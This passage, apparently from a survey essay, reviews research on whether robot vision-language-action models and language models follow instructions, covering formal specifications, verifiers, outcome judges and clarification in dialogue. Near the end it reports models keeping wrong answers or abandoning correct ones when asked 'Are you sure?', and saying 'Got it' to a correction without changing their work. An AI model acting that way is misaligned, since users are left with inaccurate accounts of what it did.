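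They also used the network's attention to estimate how much the instruction contributes to the decoder. For π0.5, the share was 26 to 28 per cent on LIBERO, 9.7 per cent on the real robot and 1.7 per cent on RoboTwin, a two-armed benchmark. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence on RoboTwin still cut success from 72.8 to 48.9 per cent, so the instruction can evidently make a large difference even when its share of attention is small. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* describes one model that gave corrections as much attention as the task itself but did not clearly benefit from their content, which suggests that text may receive a large share without affecting the result.

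The third explanation is that the words select an action from a stock of memorised movements. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed instructions or scenes in 381 trials with π0.5 and classified what the robot did. In 69 per cent of trials it performed the scene's old task, another task from its training, or a mixture of the two. For example, when told to put a plate on the cabinet, it put the bowl there, as it had in training. It followed the changed request, at least approximately, in 27 per cent, and its movements were incoherent in only 4 per cent. The researchers chose changes that would expose this behaviour, so 69 per cent is not an estimate for everyday use.

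Some trials separated the choice of target from the movement towards it. When two objects swapped places, the robot often went to the spot where its target used to be. In nine trials, the object now in that spot was also shifted ten centimetres to one side. Each time, the robot used the camera image to adjust its reach and took the wrong object.

While the robot worked on one task, Chen and colleagues also replaced the information going to the network's decoder with information computed from another task's scene and instruction. The hand then ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials with π0.5 and 121 of 200 with GR00T, and never did so without the replacement. Unlike a probe, this test shows that the information influences where the arm goes. It does not show that the words alone are responsible, because the replacement also drew on the other task's picture. The robots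 also never completed the other task. In a further test, the researchers kept the picture fixed and changed only the instruction used to compute the replacement. The predicted movements shifted towards those of the substituted task, which is better evidence that the words have an influence.

Wulff and Cangelosi used a finer version of this method, called activation patching. They ran the network on a corrupted instruction, restored one layer's activations from a run on the original instruction, and measured how far the predicted movement returned to the demonstrated one. In GR00T, reversing "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects, while naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym. The method can locate where in the network words influence a movement but cannot establish that the network interprets them correctly.

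The three explanations conflict less than they appear to. "Language is ignored" is too strong as a general claim, because random sentences lower success and GR00T can choose correctly among ten practised tasks. "Encoded but not in control" describes the failures on LIBERO-Object without explaining them. Retrieval explains more of the results, since a new request leads to an old movement whether the scene has had one task or ten. With one task, the robot repeats it, while with ten, the words can call up any of them, including the wrong one. All three groups trace the problem to demonstrations in which the network could succeed without connecting the words to the objects in view.

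### Remedies and how far they go

If the demonstrations are the cause, better ones should help. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement. They mirrored or shifted simulated scenes, replayed the robot's movements in the new layouts and kept the successful runs. They also trained the network on each original and its counterpart together. π0.5's success rate rose from 36 to 59 per cent when objects had swapped places, but only from 21 to 28 per cent when the request had changed.

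A test on a real robot arm compared training on 400 demonstrations in one layout with training on 400 spread over four layouts. With objects in new positions, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials after training on one layout and 35 of 40 after training on four. This is the largest gain in any of these studies, but the trials tested whether the robot could find an object that had moved, not whether it would switch to another object when the words changed.

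The benefit depended on what the new demonstrations varied. In one part of LIBERO, they varied the destination's location, and the robot became much less likely to put the bowl in its old place when told to put it somewhere new. But every instruction in that part was about a bowl, and the robot still picked up the bowl when the instruction named something else. A robot that has to tell two red mugs apart would therefore need demonstrations in which the instruction determines which mug to use.

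Fang and colleagues tested a small amount of such data on a real arm. They trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one main task per scene, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. In 40 trials, ten on each of four alternative tasks, the robot succeeded 3, 8 and 22 times respectively. A household user might provide two extra demonstrations per task herself if the manufacturer made retraining easy.

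They also developed a remedy that leaves the VLA itself unchanged. A second policy predicts the movement from the images alone, and the robot exaggerates whatever difference the words make:

$$a=a_{\text{images}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{images and words}}-a_{\text{images}})$$

Suppose the image-only policy would move the hand 10 centimetres towards mug A, and the words "the mug on the shelf" reduce this to 8. With ω at 1.5, the value used for π0.5, the hand moves 10 + 1.5 × (8 − 10) = 7 centimetres. The words now have more effect, but the hand still moves towards the wrong mug. If the words had made no difference, the hand would have moved 10 centimetres whatever the value of ω. A larger ω strengthens the words' effect, but too large a value makes the movements inaccurate.

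Combining this guidance with the extra demonstrations gave 8, 20 and 30 successes out of 40. It nearly doubled the memory the robot needed and lengthened each calculation from 80 to 133 milliseconds, a delay the user would hardly notice.

Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, rewards the network during training when its internal plan for a movement helps to predict the instruction better than the image alone does. Average success on four tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looked different from the training scenes, rose from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent. Lin and colleagues first train the network on short movements paired with descriptions but no images, so that it cannot rely on the picture. With this step added to ordinary training, success on real tasks reached 83.3 per cent, 45 percentage points higher than for a model without it. Both results measure task completion, which a robot can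 improve without paying closer attention to the words.

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* describes training robots to follow instructions about manner by using a separate sentence for each stage of a movement. Robots trained this way moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84 per cent of episodes, compared with 53 per cent for robots without this training. But they did not generalise to other kinds of instruction. When told which end of a carrot to grasp, they chose the correct end in 35 per cent of their successful attempts, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. LangForce, which was designed to strengthen instruction following, did not help with corrections.

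| Remedy | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged scenes (Chen and colleagues) | Success when the request changed | 21% | 28% |
| Guidance (Fang and colleagues) | Touching a newly named object, LIBERO-CF | 11.4% | 34.0% |
| Guidance (Fang and colleagues) | Completing the task with that object | 5.8% | 18.0% |
| Two extra demonstrations and guidance (Fang and colleagues) | Success on alternative tasks, real robot | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
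| A sentence for each stage (*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*) | Moving in the stated direction | 53% | 84% |

None of these remedies fully solves the problem. On Fang and colleagues' real robot, one in four attempts at the alternative tasks still failed with guidance and two extra demonstrations, and the robot had needed demonstrations of the same tasks it was tested on. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* describes some other systems that turn a correction into a symbol on the camera image, so that they don't rely on the VLA to interpret the words. The user could look at the symbol before the arm moved and see that it was on the wrong mug, without knowing anything about the network.

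## Turning an instruction into conditions that can be checked, and who can check them

A user who asks a vision-language-action model (VLA) for a mug finds out which one it has chosen only when the robot's arm starts to move. Other systems first translate the instruction into a specification. A program can then check the robot's plan against the specification, and the user can in principle read the specification before the robot moves. But only the user can say whether it matches what she meant, and experiments suggest that people find this hard to judge.

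### Three operators and one instruction

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements over time. It uses operators to combine simple statements that are true or false at any point. "Eventually", written F, requires a statement to be true at some point. "Always", written G, requires it to be true at every point. "Until", written U, requires one statement to be true at every point before a second becomes true, and the second must become true at some point.

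Suppose the user says, "Put the red mug next to the kettle, then fill the kettle, and don't move the sugar bowl." Let m mean that mug A is next to the kettle, f that the kettle is full, and b that the sugar bowl is out of its place. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", a first attempt might be

$$F(m\land F f)\;\land\;G\,\neg b$$

The mug must be next to the kettle at some point, the kettle must be full then or later, and the sugar bowl must always be in its place.

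This formula has two faults. It lets the robot fill the kettle first, because a kettle that is already full when the mug arrives satisfies "then or later". Quartey points out the same gap in a formula for visiting a kitchen and then a fridge. The prohibition also has no end. It would forbid the robot to move the bowl next week, and no finite record could show that the robot had obeyed it. "Until" repairs both faults:

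$$(\neg f\;U\;m)\;\land\;\big(\neg b\;U\;(m\land f\land\neg b)\big)$$

The kettle must now stay unfilled until the mug is next to it, and the bowl must stay in place until both jobs are done. But if the kettle was already full when the user spoke, no plan can satisfy the new formula, whereas a person would just skip filling it. Whoever writes the formula has to decide how to handle cases like this, which the user never mentioned.

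### LIMP, from a sentence to a plan

*Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) describes LIMP, a system in which a language model writes the formula. The robot first drives around with a camera that records colour and depth, and builds an unlabelled three-dimensional map.

When the user gives an instruction, GPT-4 translates it in two steps. It first writes an ordinary formula whose statements are just the names of objects. It then rewrites the formula using three robot skills (near, pick and release) and eight spatial relations. In this notation, "bring the red mug by the sink to the kettle" would become F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ F D))), with these statements:

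| | Statement |
|---|---|
| A | `near[red_mug::isnextto(sink)]` |
| B | `pick[red_mug::isnextto(sink)]` |
| C | `near[kettle]` |
| D | `release[red_mug::isnextto(sink), kettle]` |

The part inside the brackets is a referent descriptor, which names an object and the relations that identify it. Descriptors can form chains, so "the yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove" becomes `yellow_cabinet::isabove(fridge::isnextto(stove))`.

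LIMP then shows the user the list of descriptors and prompts her to confirm that it matches her intention. It also shows the steps of the task, translated back into English by fixed rules. In the paper's example, the first step is for the robot to be near the green plush toy without having picked it up yet. If the user answers no and explains what is wrong, GPT-4 generates a new formula. Quartey and colleagues found that a few such exchanges raised the share of successful plans.

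Next, LIMP builds a map for this instruction alone. Vision models find every mug, sink and kettle in the recorded pictures and mark them on the three-dimensional map. A program then tests the spatial relations in the instruction and drops the objects that don't satisfy them. Two objects are "next to" each other if the distance between them is below a threshold. "Left" and "right" depend on the point where the map starts, so LIMP could take "left of the kettle" to mean the opposite of what the user sees from her side of the counter.

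Finally, LIMP converts the formula into a finite-state machine whose states record how much of the task is done, and picks a route through it to the finished state. For each movement, it marks the places that would advance the task and those that would break a rule. Its path planner treats the forbidden places as obstacles.

The dialogue may not reveal the problem of the two red mugs. If the user says only "the red mug", the descriptor is `red_mug`, which matches her words, so she has no reason to object. LIMP searches for the objects only after the dialogue, when both mugs match the descriptor and the planner accepts the space around either one as a goal. SHRDLU would have stopped because it required exactly one match. The user could see both mugs marked in LIMP's three-dimensional viewer, but she can't use the dialogue to correct what the vision models found.

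### Results against other planners

Quartey and colleagues tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. They compared it with two baselines, one that used a language model to choose a sequence of skills and one that used it to write code. Both baselines had the same GPT-4 model and LIMP's descriptors, object search and path planner, so the comparison mostly measures the formula's contribution. The table gives the share of instructions for which each system, without help from the dialogue, produced a plan that met every constraint. The last row is calculated from the others.

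| Kind of instruction | Number | LIMP | Choosing skills | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed object descriptions | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complicated wording | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Simple, fixed phrasing | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex order and timing | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Order, timing and spatial relations | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |
| All | 150 | 79% | 63% | 55% |

The formula helped most with instructions about order and avoidance, which temporal logic can express exactly. On instructions with complicated wording, LIMP did worse than the system that chose skills directly. It put the steps in the right order for only 80 per cent of them, so most of its failures there began in the translation. The experiments used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and current models would probably translate better.

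### What a proof covers

LIMP builds its plans from the formula so that they satisfy it by design, which researchers call "correct by construction". A plan will still miss the user's meaning if the formula does. In his dissertation, Quartey adds that a plan's correctness also depends on the objects matched with the formula and on the system's model of what each action does.

| What goes wrong | Does the proof prevent it? |
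|---|---|
| The translation drops "by the sink", and the robot takes mug B | No, because mug B satisfies the formula |
| The vision model labels a red bowl as a mug | No, because the plan is correct according to the map |
| Someone moves mug A after the robot has made its map | No, because LIMP assumes that nothing has changed |
| Mug A slips out of the gripper | No, because the plan assumes that gripping works |
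| The planned path enters a forbidden area | Yes |

Even a faithful translation can lose detail from the instruction. LIMP's `release` statement becomes true when the robot lets go of the mug while the robot is near the kettle. The formula does not include the final distance between the mug and the kettle.

A specification is too loose if it accepts results the user does not want, and too strict if it rejects results she would be happy with. "A red mug is within ten centimetres of the kettle" is too loose because it accepts mug B. "Mug A is within ten centimetres of the kettle, on its left" is too strict if she does not care about the side. Researchers use "soundness" and "completeness" for avoiding these two faults but disagree on which term means which, so a reader who sees a specification called "sound" needs to check how that paper defines the word.

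### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Papers on temporal logic often describe formulas as readable by people. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors. They then ran a test with 62 people from the general public and from formal methods research groups. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to the operators above.

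Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's plans. The participant had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants practised first and earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

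Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33 per cent, but half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

People were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The user in the kitchen could do the same with "a red mug is next to the kettle", picturing her own mug there and approving the condition without thinking of the guests' mug.

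Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although people preferred the English. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. The others were only slightly more confident when they were right. A user's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a specification is right.

The task was harder than answering LIMP's question about a list of objects, because participants had to consider every possible plan in an unfamiliar game. The results suggest that being able to read the words in a specification is not enough to check it, though they do not give an error rate for household instructions. Siu and colleagues recommend testing other approaches that let people choose between several specifications or show them examples of the behaviour each one allows.

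### A specification in the user's own terms

Some researchers try to make the specification easier to confirm. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, which checks LLM-generated programs in Ansible, a language for setting up computers. The user confirms a precise query, written in near-ordinary language, about actions she would recognise, such as installing a package. Astrogator then works out what the program would do and compares that with the query.

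This means she doesn't have to check details that only an expert would know. For example, a generated program might install a package under a name that works on one version of Linux but not on another. Another program, meant to replace a setting called "key", would also have overwritten one called "keys".

On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83 per cent of the correct programs and identified 92 per cent of the incorrect ones. These figures measure how well the verifier compares a program with a query, not how well people read queries. Councilman and colleagues expect a query to leave out some of what the user intends. For example, a request to create a file doesn't specify the file's owner, so many different programs would satisfy it.

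### Examples the user can judge

A person who cannot judge a rule may still be able to judge an example. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that software should learn as much as possible from each question it asks the user. He describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they behave differently, and asks the user whether a particular output is what she wants.

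Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the elements two lists share. TiCoder might ask her whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should return 2, 2. If she says no, because she wants each number only once, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of generated programs they evaluated correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder. The developers could read code, so the study doesn't show how well examples work for people who can't.

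In the kitchen, the robot could use pictures as the examples. If its candidate specifications differ on the mug and the sugar bowl, it could show the user a picture of mug B beside the kettle, then one of mug A beside the kettle with the bowl pushed aside, and ask whether each is acceptable. She can reject both without knowing that a specification exists. The first picture also reminds her that there are two red mugs, which is not clear from the words "a red mug".

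Examples can expose errors that experts miss. Lahiri describes a specification for the shared-elements program that expert reviewers had rated "strong". It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result always satisfies it, because it has no elements to break the rule. Similarly, a robot could satisfy "every mug the robot moves ends up next to the kettle" by moving nothing. Software caught the reviewers' mistake by changing a correct result and testing whether the specification still accepted it.

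Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, use examples to find which part of a specification is wrong. Their system splits a request into separate requirements and writes tests for each. For the mug instruction, the requirements would cover the mug's position, the order of the steps and the sugar bowl staying in place. If the specification accepted a scene in which the bowl had moved, the system would rewrite only the clause about the bowl. With Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 86.6 per cent on a benchmark of programming specifications. The right answers for its tests came from a reference program, but no such program exists for "put the red mug next to the kettle", so the user would have to supply the answers.

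### When several translations agree

Asking the user to check a specification takes up her time, so researchers have looked for ways to check it without her. A system can have a language model translate the same request many times and keep the most common result. But translations from one model often contain the same mistake.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a program that finds the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and returns −1 if there is no such place. Of 30 specifications from one model, five were right and eight shared a single error, which was to accept −1 even when such a place existed. This is like letting a robot report "there is no red mug" while one stands on the counter. The wrong specification won the vote by eight to five. More samples would not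 help, because at the same rates 3,000 samples would give about 800 votes to the error and 500 to the right answer.

Round-trip translation is another check. The model translates a specification into ordinary language and back, and a solver, a program that can prove two formulas equivalent, compares the result with the original. This can detect a specification that the model cannot describe reliably. But if "by the sink" was lost when the instruction was first turned into a specification, the model can still pass by translating the shorter specification accurately in both directions. The ordinary-language description would be more useful if it were read back to the user, who could compare it with what she meant.

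Dai and colleagues instead make the model write the specification in two languages. Their software collects ten sample specifications and cuts them into fragments in two ways. Each set of fragments becomes the vocabulary of a small formal language. Both languages can express all the samples, but the same specification has a different structure in each, so the model can't copy the structure from one language to the other. The model writes ten specifications in each language. The method accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

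The tests used two sets of programming tasks and three model settings. A specification counted as correct if it accepted the right outputs and rejected the outputs of faulty programs. The table shows the share of tasks for which each method accepted at least one specification, and the share of accepted specifications that were correct, averaged over tasks and settings.

| | Simpler tasks: accepted one | Simpler tasks: correct | Harder tasks: accepted one | Harder tasks: correct |
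|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 73% | 33% | 49% | 20% |
| Round-trip translation | 65% | 37% | 52% | 18% |
| Two languages | 30% | 51% | 9% | 47% |

Out of 100 simpler tasks, voting would accept roughly 24 correct specifications and 49 wrong ones, while the two-language method would accept about 15 of each. Missing some correct specifications to avoid many wrong ones is usually a good trade for a kitchen robot, because the robot can ask the user about the requests left unresolved. Even so, about half of the specifications the two-language method accepts are wrong.

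Using two languages reduced shared errors but did not eliminate them. On the simpler tasks, two wrong specifications were wrong in the same way 25 per cent of the time when both were in the same language, and 22 per cent of the time when they were in different languages. On the harder tasks, the rate fell from 10 to 6 per cent. Most of the wrong specifications that got through came from tasks where none of the original samples was right.

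Disagreement between the languages can also reveal an ambiguous request. One task asked whether a word or any of its rotations appears inside another word, but didn't say what the answer should be if the second word is empty. In one language, eight of the model's ten specifications required "no" in that case, and in the other, all ten required "yes". When the model had written specifications directly, 13 of the 22 valid ones also required "yes", so a majority vote would have hidden the ambiguity. A system that detected such a split could ask the user about that case.

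The requests in these experiments were for programs, and such requests contain most of what the model needs. But thehrase "the red mug" doesn't include the fact that the user drank from mug A this morning. A model could translate the phrase perfectly into any number of languages, and all the translations would agree on "a red mug" without specifying which one.

### Screening each step

A specification approved before the task starts cannot cover everything the robot will do, so some systems also check each step as it comes up. Some software products similarly use classifiers to screen an agent's commands. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) presents a step verifier called VEGAS for simulated household robots. At each step, the agent's model proposes 16 candidate actions, each with a written reason. A second model judges every candidate five times, and the agent carries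 out the one with the most approvals.

Recordings of successful tasks contain no mistakes for a verifier to learn from. The researchers therefore had a language model write failed versions, in which the agent brought an apple instead of a banana or put something on the sofa instead of the bed. The table shows the share of tasks completed on LangR, a set of household tasks, with no verifier, an untrained verifier, and a verifier trained on those failures.

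| | No verifier | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Tasks that describe an object indirectly | 59% | 48% | 62% |
| Tasks with several objects | 25% | 30% | 34% |

The untrained verifier made the agent worse at finding described objects, so adding a second model is not always a safeguard. Training the verifier helped, but only modestly for described objects.

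In one example, the user asks the agent to move a book to "the large comfortable lounging spot". The agent proposes to look for an armchair, but the verifier rejects this because the phrase should mean the sofa, which is also the benchmark's answer. The verifier's check is based on how people usually use such phrases, so it can be wrong about what a particular user means. If this user always reads in her armchair, the agent's proposal was right.

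Singhi and colleagues also trained a verifier that received only text, including the agent's reasons for its proposed action, and no camera image. With this verifier, the agent still completed 71 per cent of the LangR tasks. The agent's reasons usually describe the scene, which may explain why the image added nothing, but the verifier then depends on that description. If the agent mistakes another mug for the user's and writes "the user's red mug is on the shelf, so I should go to the shelf", the action follows logically from the description, and the verifier has no independent evidence of the mistake.

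### Checking the final scene

Other systems judge the outcome. Simulators usually do this with fixed rules about the positions of objects, and the rules often leave out things a person would notice. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a simulator counting a mug as correctly placed under a coffee dispenser although it was lying on its side. In another case, the robot was supposed to lower the heat under a kettle. It turned the knob up, but the knob was still within the "low" range, so the simulator recorded a success.

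PROVE writes the conditions for success before it looks at the result. A vision-language model first lists conditions from the instruction alone, then revises them using a picture of the scene before the robot acted and a picture of the target object. An image generator draws what the finished task might look like, and the model uses this goal image to make the conditions more exact. The model then compares the final conditions with pictures from three cameras taken at the end of the task. The task counts as a success only if every condition is visibly true.

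Lyu and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels for 6,500 attempts at 65 kitchen actions in a simulator.

| | Agreed with people | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator's own rules | 69.1% | 22.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, judging directly | 86.1% | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Conditions from the instruction alone | 82.5% | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| Conditions revised with the scene and target | 87.9% | 18.0% | 7.8% |
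| PROVE, with the goal image as well | 96.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| PROVE, shown the goal image again while judging | 90.4% | 13.3% | 6.9% |

Two people who labelled the same attempts agreed 95.4 per cent of the time, so PROVE matches a person's labels about as often as another person does. The last row supports hiding the goal image from the final check. The image shows only one acceptable result, and a model that sees it probably marks down others that are just as good.

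The simulator's rules also overstated how well robots perform. One policy succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts according to the rules but only 46 per cent according to PROVE. Across four policies, when the two methods' verdicts differed, people who did not know which method had produced which verdict agreed with PROVE 95 per cent of the time. Many success rates for VLAs rest on a simulator's own rules and may therefore be too high.

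### "Next to the kettle" as an end condition

The table applies PROVE's three stages to the instruction "put the red mug next to the kettle".

| What the model sees | Conditions it might write |
|---|---|
| The instruction | A red mug is near the kettle, the gripper has let go, and the cupboard is closed |
| The scene and a picture of the target | The mug in the picture is on the counter near the kettle, and the gripper has let go. The cupboard was already open, so it can stay open |
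| The goal image | The mug is also upright, rests fully on the counter and is within a hand's width of the kettle |

The goal image has to show the mug on a particular side of the kettle, so the conditions would be too strict if the model copied that side into them.

A plain distance test, like the one LIMP uses to identify objects, would be looser. With a threshold of 25 centimetres between the objects' centres, a 10-centimetre-tall mug standing on the lid of a 20-centimetre-tall kettle would count as "next to" the kettle, because their centres are 15 centimetres apart. PROVE rules this out by requiring the mug to rest on the counter.

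The final scene is much less informative about the sugar bowl. "Don't move the sugar bowl" applies to the whole task, so checking it requires a record from start to finish. If the robot picked up the bowl to make room and put it back, the last pictures would look the same as if it had obeyed. The model might also miss a movement of two centimetres unless it compared the bowl's exact position with the earlier picture.

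### A verifier with the same wrong mug

PROVE receives a picture of the target object. In a home, something has to choose that picture. If the robot chooses it after deciding that "the red mug" means mug B, every later condition will be about mug B. When the robot puts mug B upright on the counter, a few centimetres from the kettle, the verifier will correctly find that every condition is true, even if the user meant a different mug.

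Whether a verifier can catch this mistake depends on the information it receives.

| What the verifier receives | Would it notice mug B? |
|---|---|
| The robot's written reasons and chosen target | No |
| The condition "a red mug is next to the kettle" | No |
| The user's words and a picture with both mugs | Only by guessing differently from the robot |
| A picture of mug A that the user picked | Yes, if it can tell the mugs apart |

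Suppose the robot takes the wrong mug in 20 of every 100 requests. A verifier that knows the right mug and catches 90 per cent of those mistakes would leave two. If the verifier instead repeats the robot's misreading in half of the 20 cases, it misses all ten of those and one of the other ten, so 11 mistakes remain. A test in kitchens with only one red mug would not reveal this difference, because there would be no second red mug to confuse it with.

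Before the robot moves, the user can supply the missing information by tapping the right mug in a picture, without reading a formula. The planner and the verifier should then both use her choice.

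## From 2023: experiments on whether people and language models reach a shared understanding

A user can tap a picture to show which mug she means, but she and the agent have to clarify many other requests by talking. The tangram pairs asked questions, acknowledged each other and made corrections until they agreed. Language models can write the same kinds of sentences, and researchers have begun to test whether doing so leads to the same agreement.

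### How often models ask and acknowledge

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) started with 300 typed conversations between people. In each, one person had an expert role, either supporting someone in distress, teaching English or persuading someone to give to charity. At each of the expert's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled both the experts' messages and GPT-3.5's.

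| Share of messages | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Emotional support: acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Emotional support: clarification question | 3.1% | 0% |
| Teaching: follow-up question | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Teaching: acknowledgement | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| Teaching: clarification question | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion: follow-up question | 8.2% | 1.7% |
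| Persuasion: acknowledgement | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| Persuasion: clarification question | 0.3% | 0% |

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely to contain one of these acts. The counting rule probably exaggerates the gap in acknowledgements, because a message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, and chatbots rarely reply with just "I see". That rule did not apply to clarification questions, which GPT-3.5 almost never asked.

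The researchers traced part of the gap to training on preferences, which teaches a model to produce answers that raters prefer. The more of this training they gave a small open model, the less often it asked questions or gave acknowledgements where people had done so. In the training data, 18.4 per cent of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8 per cent of the preferred ones. A rater who compares single answers has little reason to favour a question, because it helps only after the user replies.

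Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions did not solve the problem. In the emotional-support conversations, its follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 per cent of messages, well above the human rate. Its clarification questions rose from none to 1.2 per cent, but their placement matched that of people's clarification questions no better than chance.

### Real conversations with assistants

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, while users did so in 6 per cent of theirs. Users also corrected the assistant or reworded their request in about 23 per cent of turns.

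In a third set of conversations, a person played the assistant and helped users with tasks such as bookings. These assistants also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of turns, yet users corrected or reworded in just 7 per cent. A low rate of questions is therefore not a fault in itself. Booking requests may be easier to understand than the open-ended requests people make to ChatGPT, in which case the same rate of questions would leave more misunderstandings with ChatGPT.

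Users who had just corrected, reworded or restarted a request were also more likely to do so again. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance of such a turn was 12 per cent at the start of a conversation and 30 per cent after another such turn. This does not show that one misunderstanding caused the next, because a difficult request could cause both.

The researchers then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 real opening requests. Models released in 2024 and early 2025 did the right thing 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed and 2 per cent of the time when one was. Their average score was 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. But the labels for whether a question was needed came from a program that predicted what the user would do next, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" was labelled as needing clarification,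 though many users would rather have an answer.

Later models differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 300 sessions in which agents worked on seven tasks in a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question typically came about halfway through the work, by which time an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

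Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in real use, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice of approaches 35 per cent of the time and to clarify a vague request 13 per cent of the time. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. The figures come mostly from software work, so they are weak evidence of how the same models would handle an ambiguous reference to a physical object, such as "the red mug" when there are two.

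### What a model does when the user objects

Users can also start a repair themselves, and how useful this is depends on how the model responds. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models about 5,100 maths problems, half of them unanswerable because information was missing. They then challenged every answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?"

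GPT-4o kept more than 99 per cent of its correct answers to the solvable problems, but also over 70 per cent of its wrong answers. A DeepSeek model corrected between 45 and 70 per cent of its wrong answers, depending on the type of problem and challenge. But when asked "Are you sure?", it kept only 57 per cent of its correct answers to solvable problems.

In the kitchen, the user would therefore learn more about the model's habits than about the mug by asking "Are you sure?" If she asks "Which mug will you take?" instead, she can compare the answer with the mug she meant.

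A model that accepts a correction may not carry it out. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) measured separately how often models acknowledged a correction and how often they changed their work. The difference was modest overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged corrections slightly more often than it acted on them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse. The gap was clearest in programming tasks, where later code depends on early assumptions. Users therefore have reason to check the new result after correcting an agent, even if it replied "Got it".

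### A puzzle for a person and a model

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a task that shows whether two partners ended up with the same thing in mind, which counts of questions and corrections cannot show. The task follows the puzzle experiments by Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, in which a helper tells a worker how to arrange pieces.

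The helper sees a target pattern of four pieces, and the worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar. They communicate by typing. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more, which used the same four pieces in new arrangements, so agreeing on names for them would have helped. The researchers paired each of 40 people with GPT-4.1, half of them as helpers and half as workers. In half of the pairs, the helper received a picture of the worker's layout whenever the worker sent a message, and in the other half the helper never saw the layout.

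A puzzle counted as solved only if the final layout matched the target exactly. A second model, GPT-5.2, labelled each message as a presentation ("place the red piece at the top"), a clarification ("which red piece?"), a repair, or an acceptance ("Done. What is next?").

| | Expected from experiments with pairs of people | Found with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a shared view on accuracy | More puzzles solved | More puzzles solved |
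| Accuracy over the four puzzles | Improves | No significant change |
| Amount of talk without a shared view | More words | No significant difference |
| Clarifications and repairs without a shared view | More | Fewer |
| Words the partners have in common | A growing set of agreed names | A small set that shrank |

The fourth row is the most worrying for someone who gives instructions to an agent she can't watch. These pairs asked fewer questions, when more could have made up for the missing view. The messages suggest that people may have asked less because the replies didn't help them. In one exchange, a person placed a piece as instructed and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the layout and went on to the next piece, without again describing the one just placed so that the person could check it.

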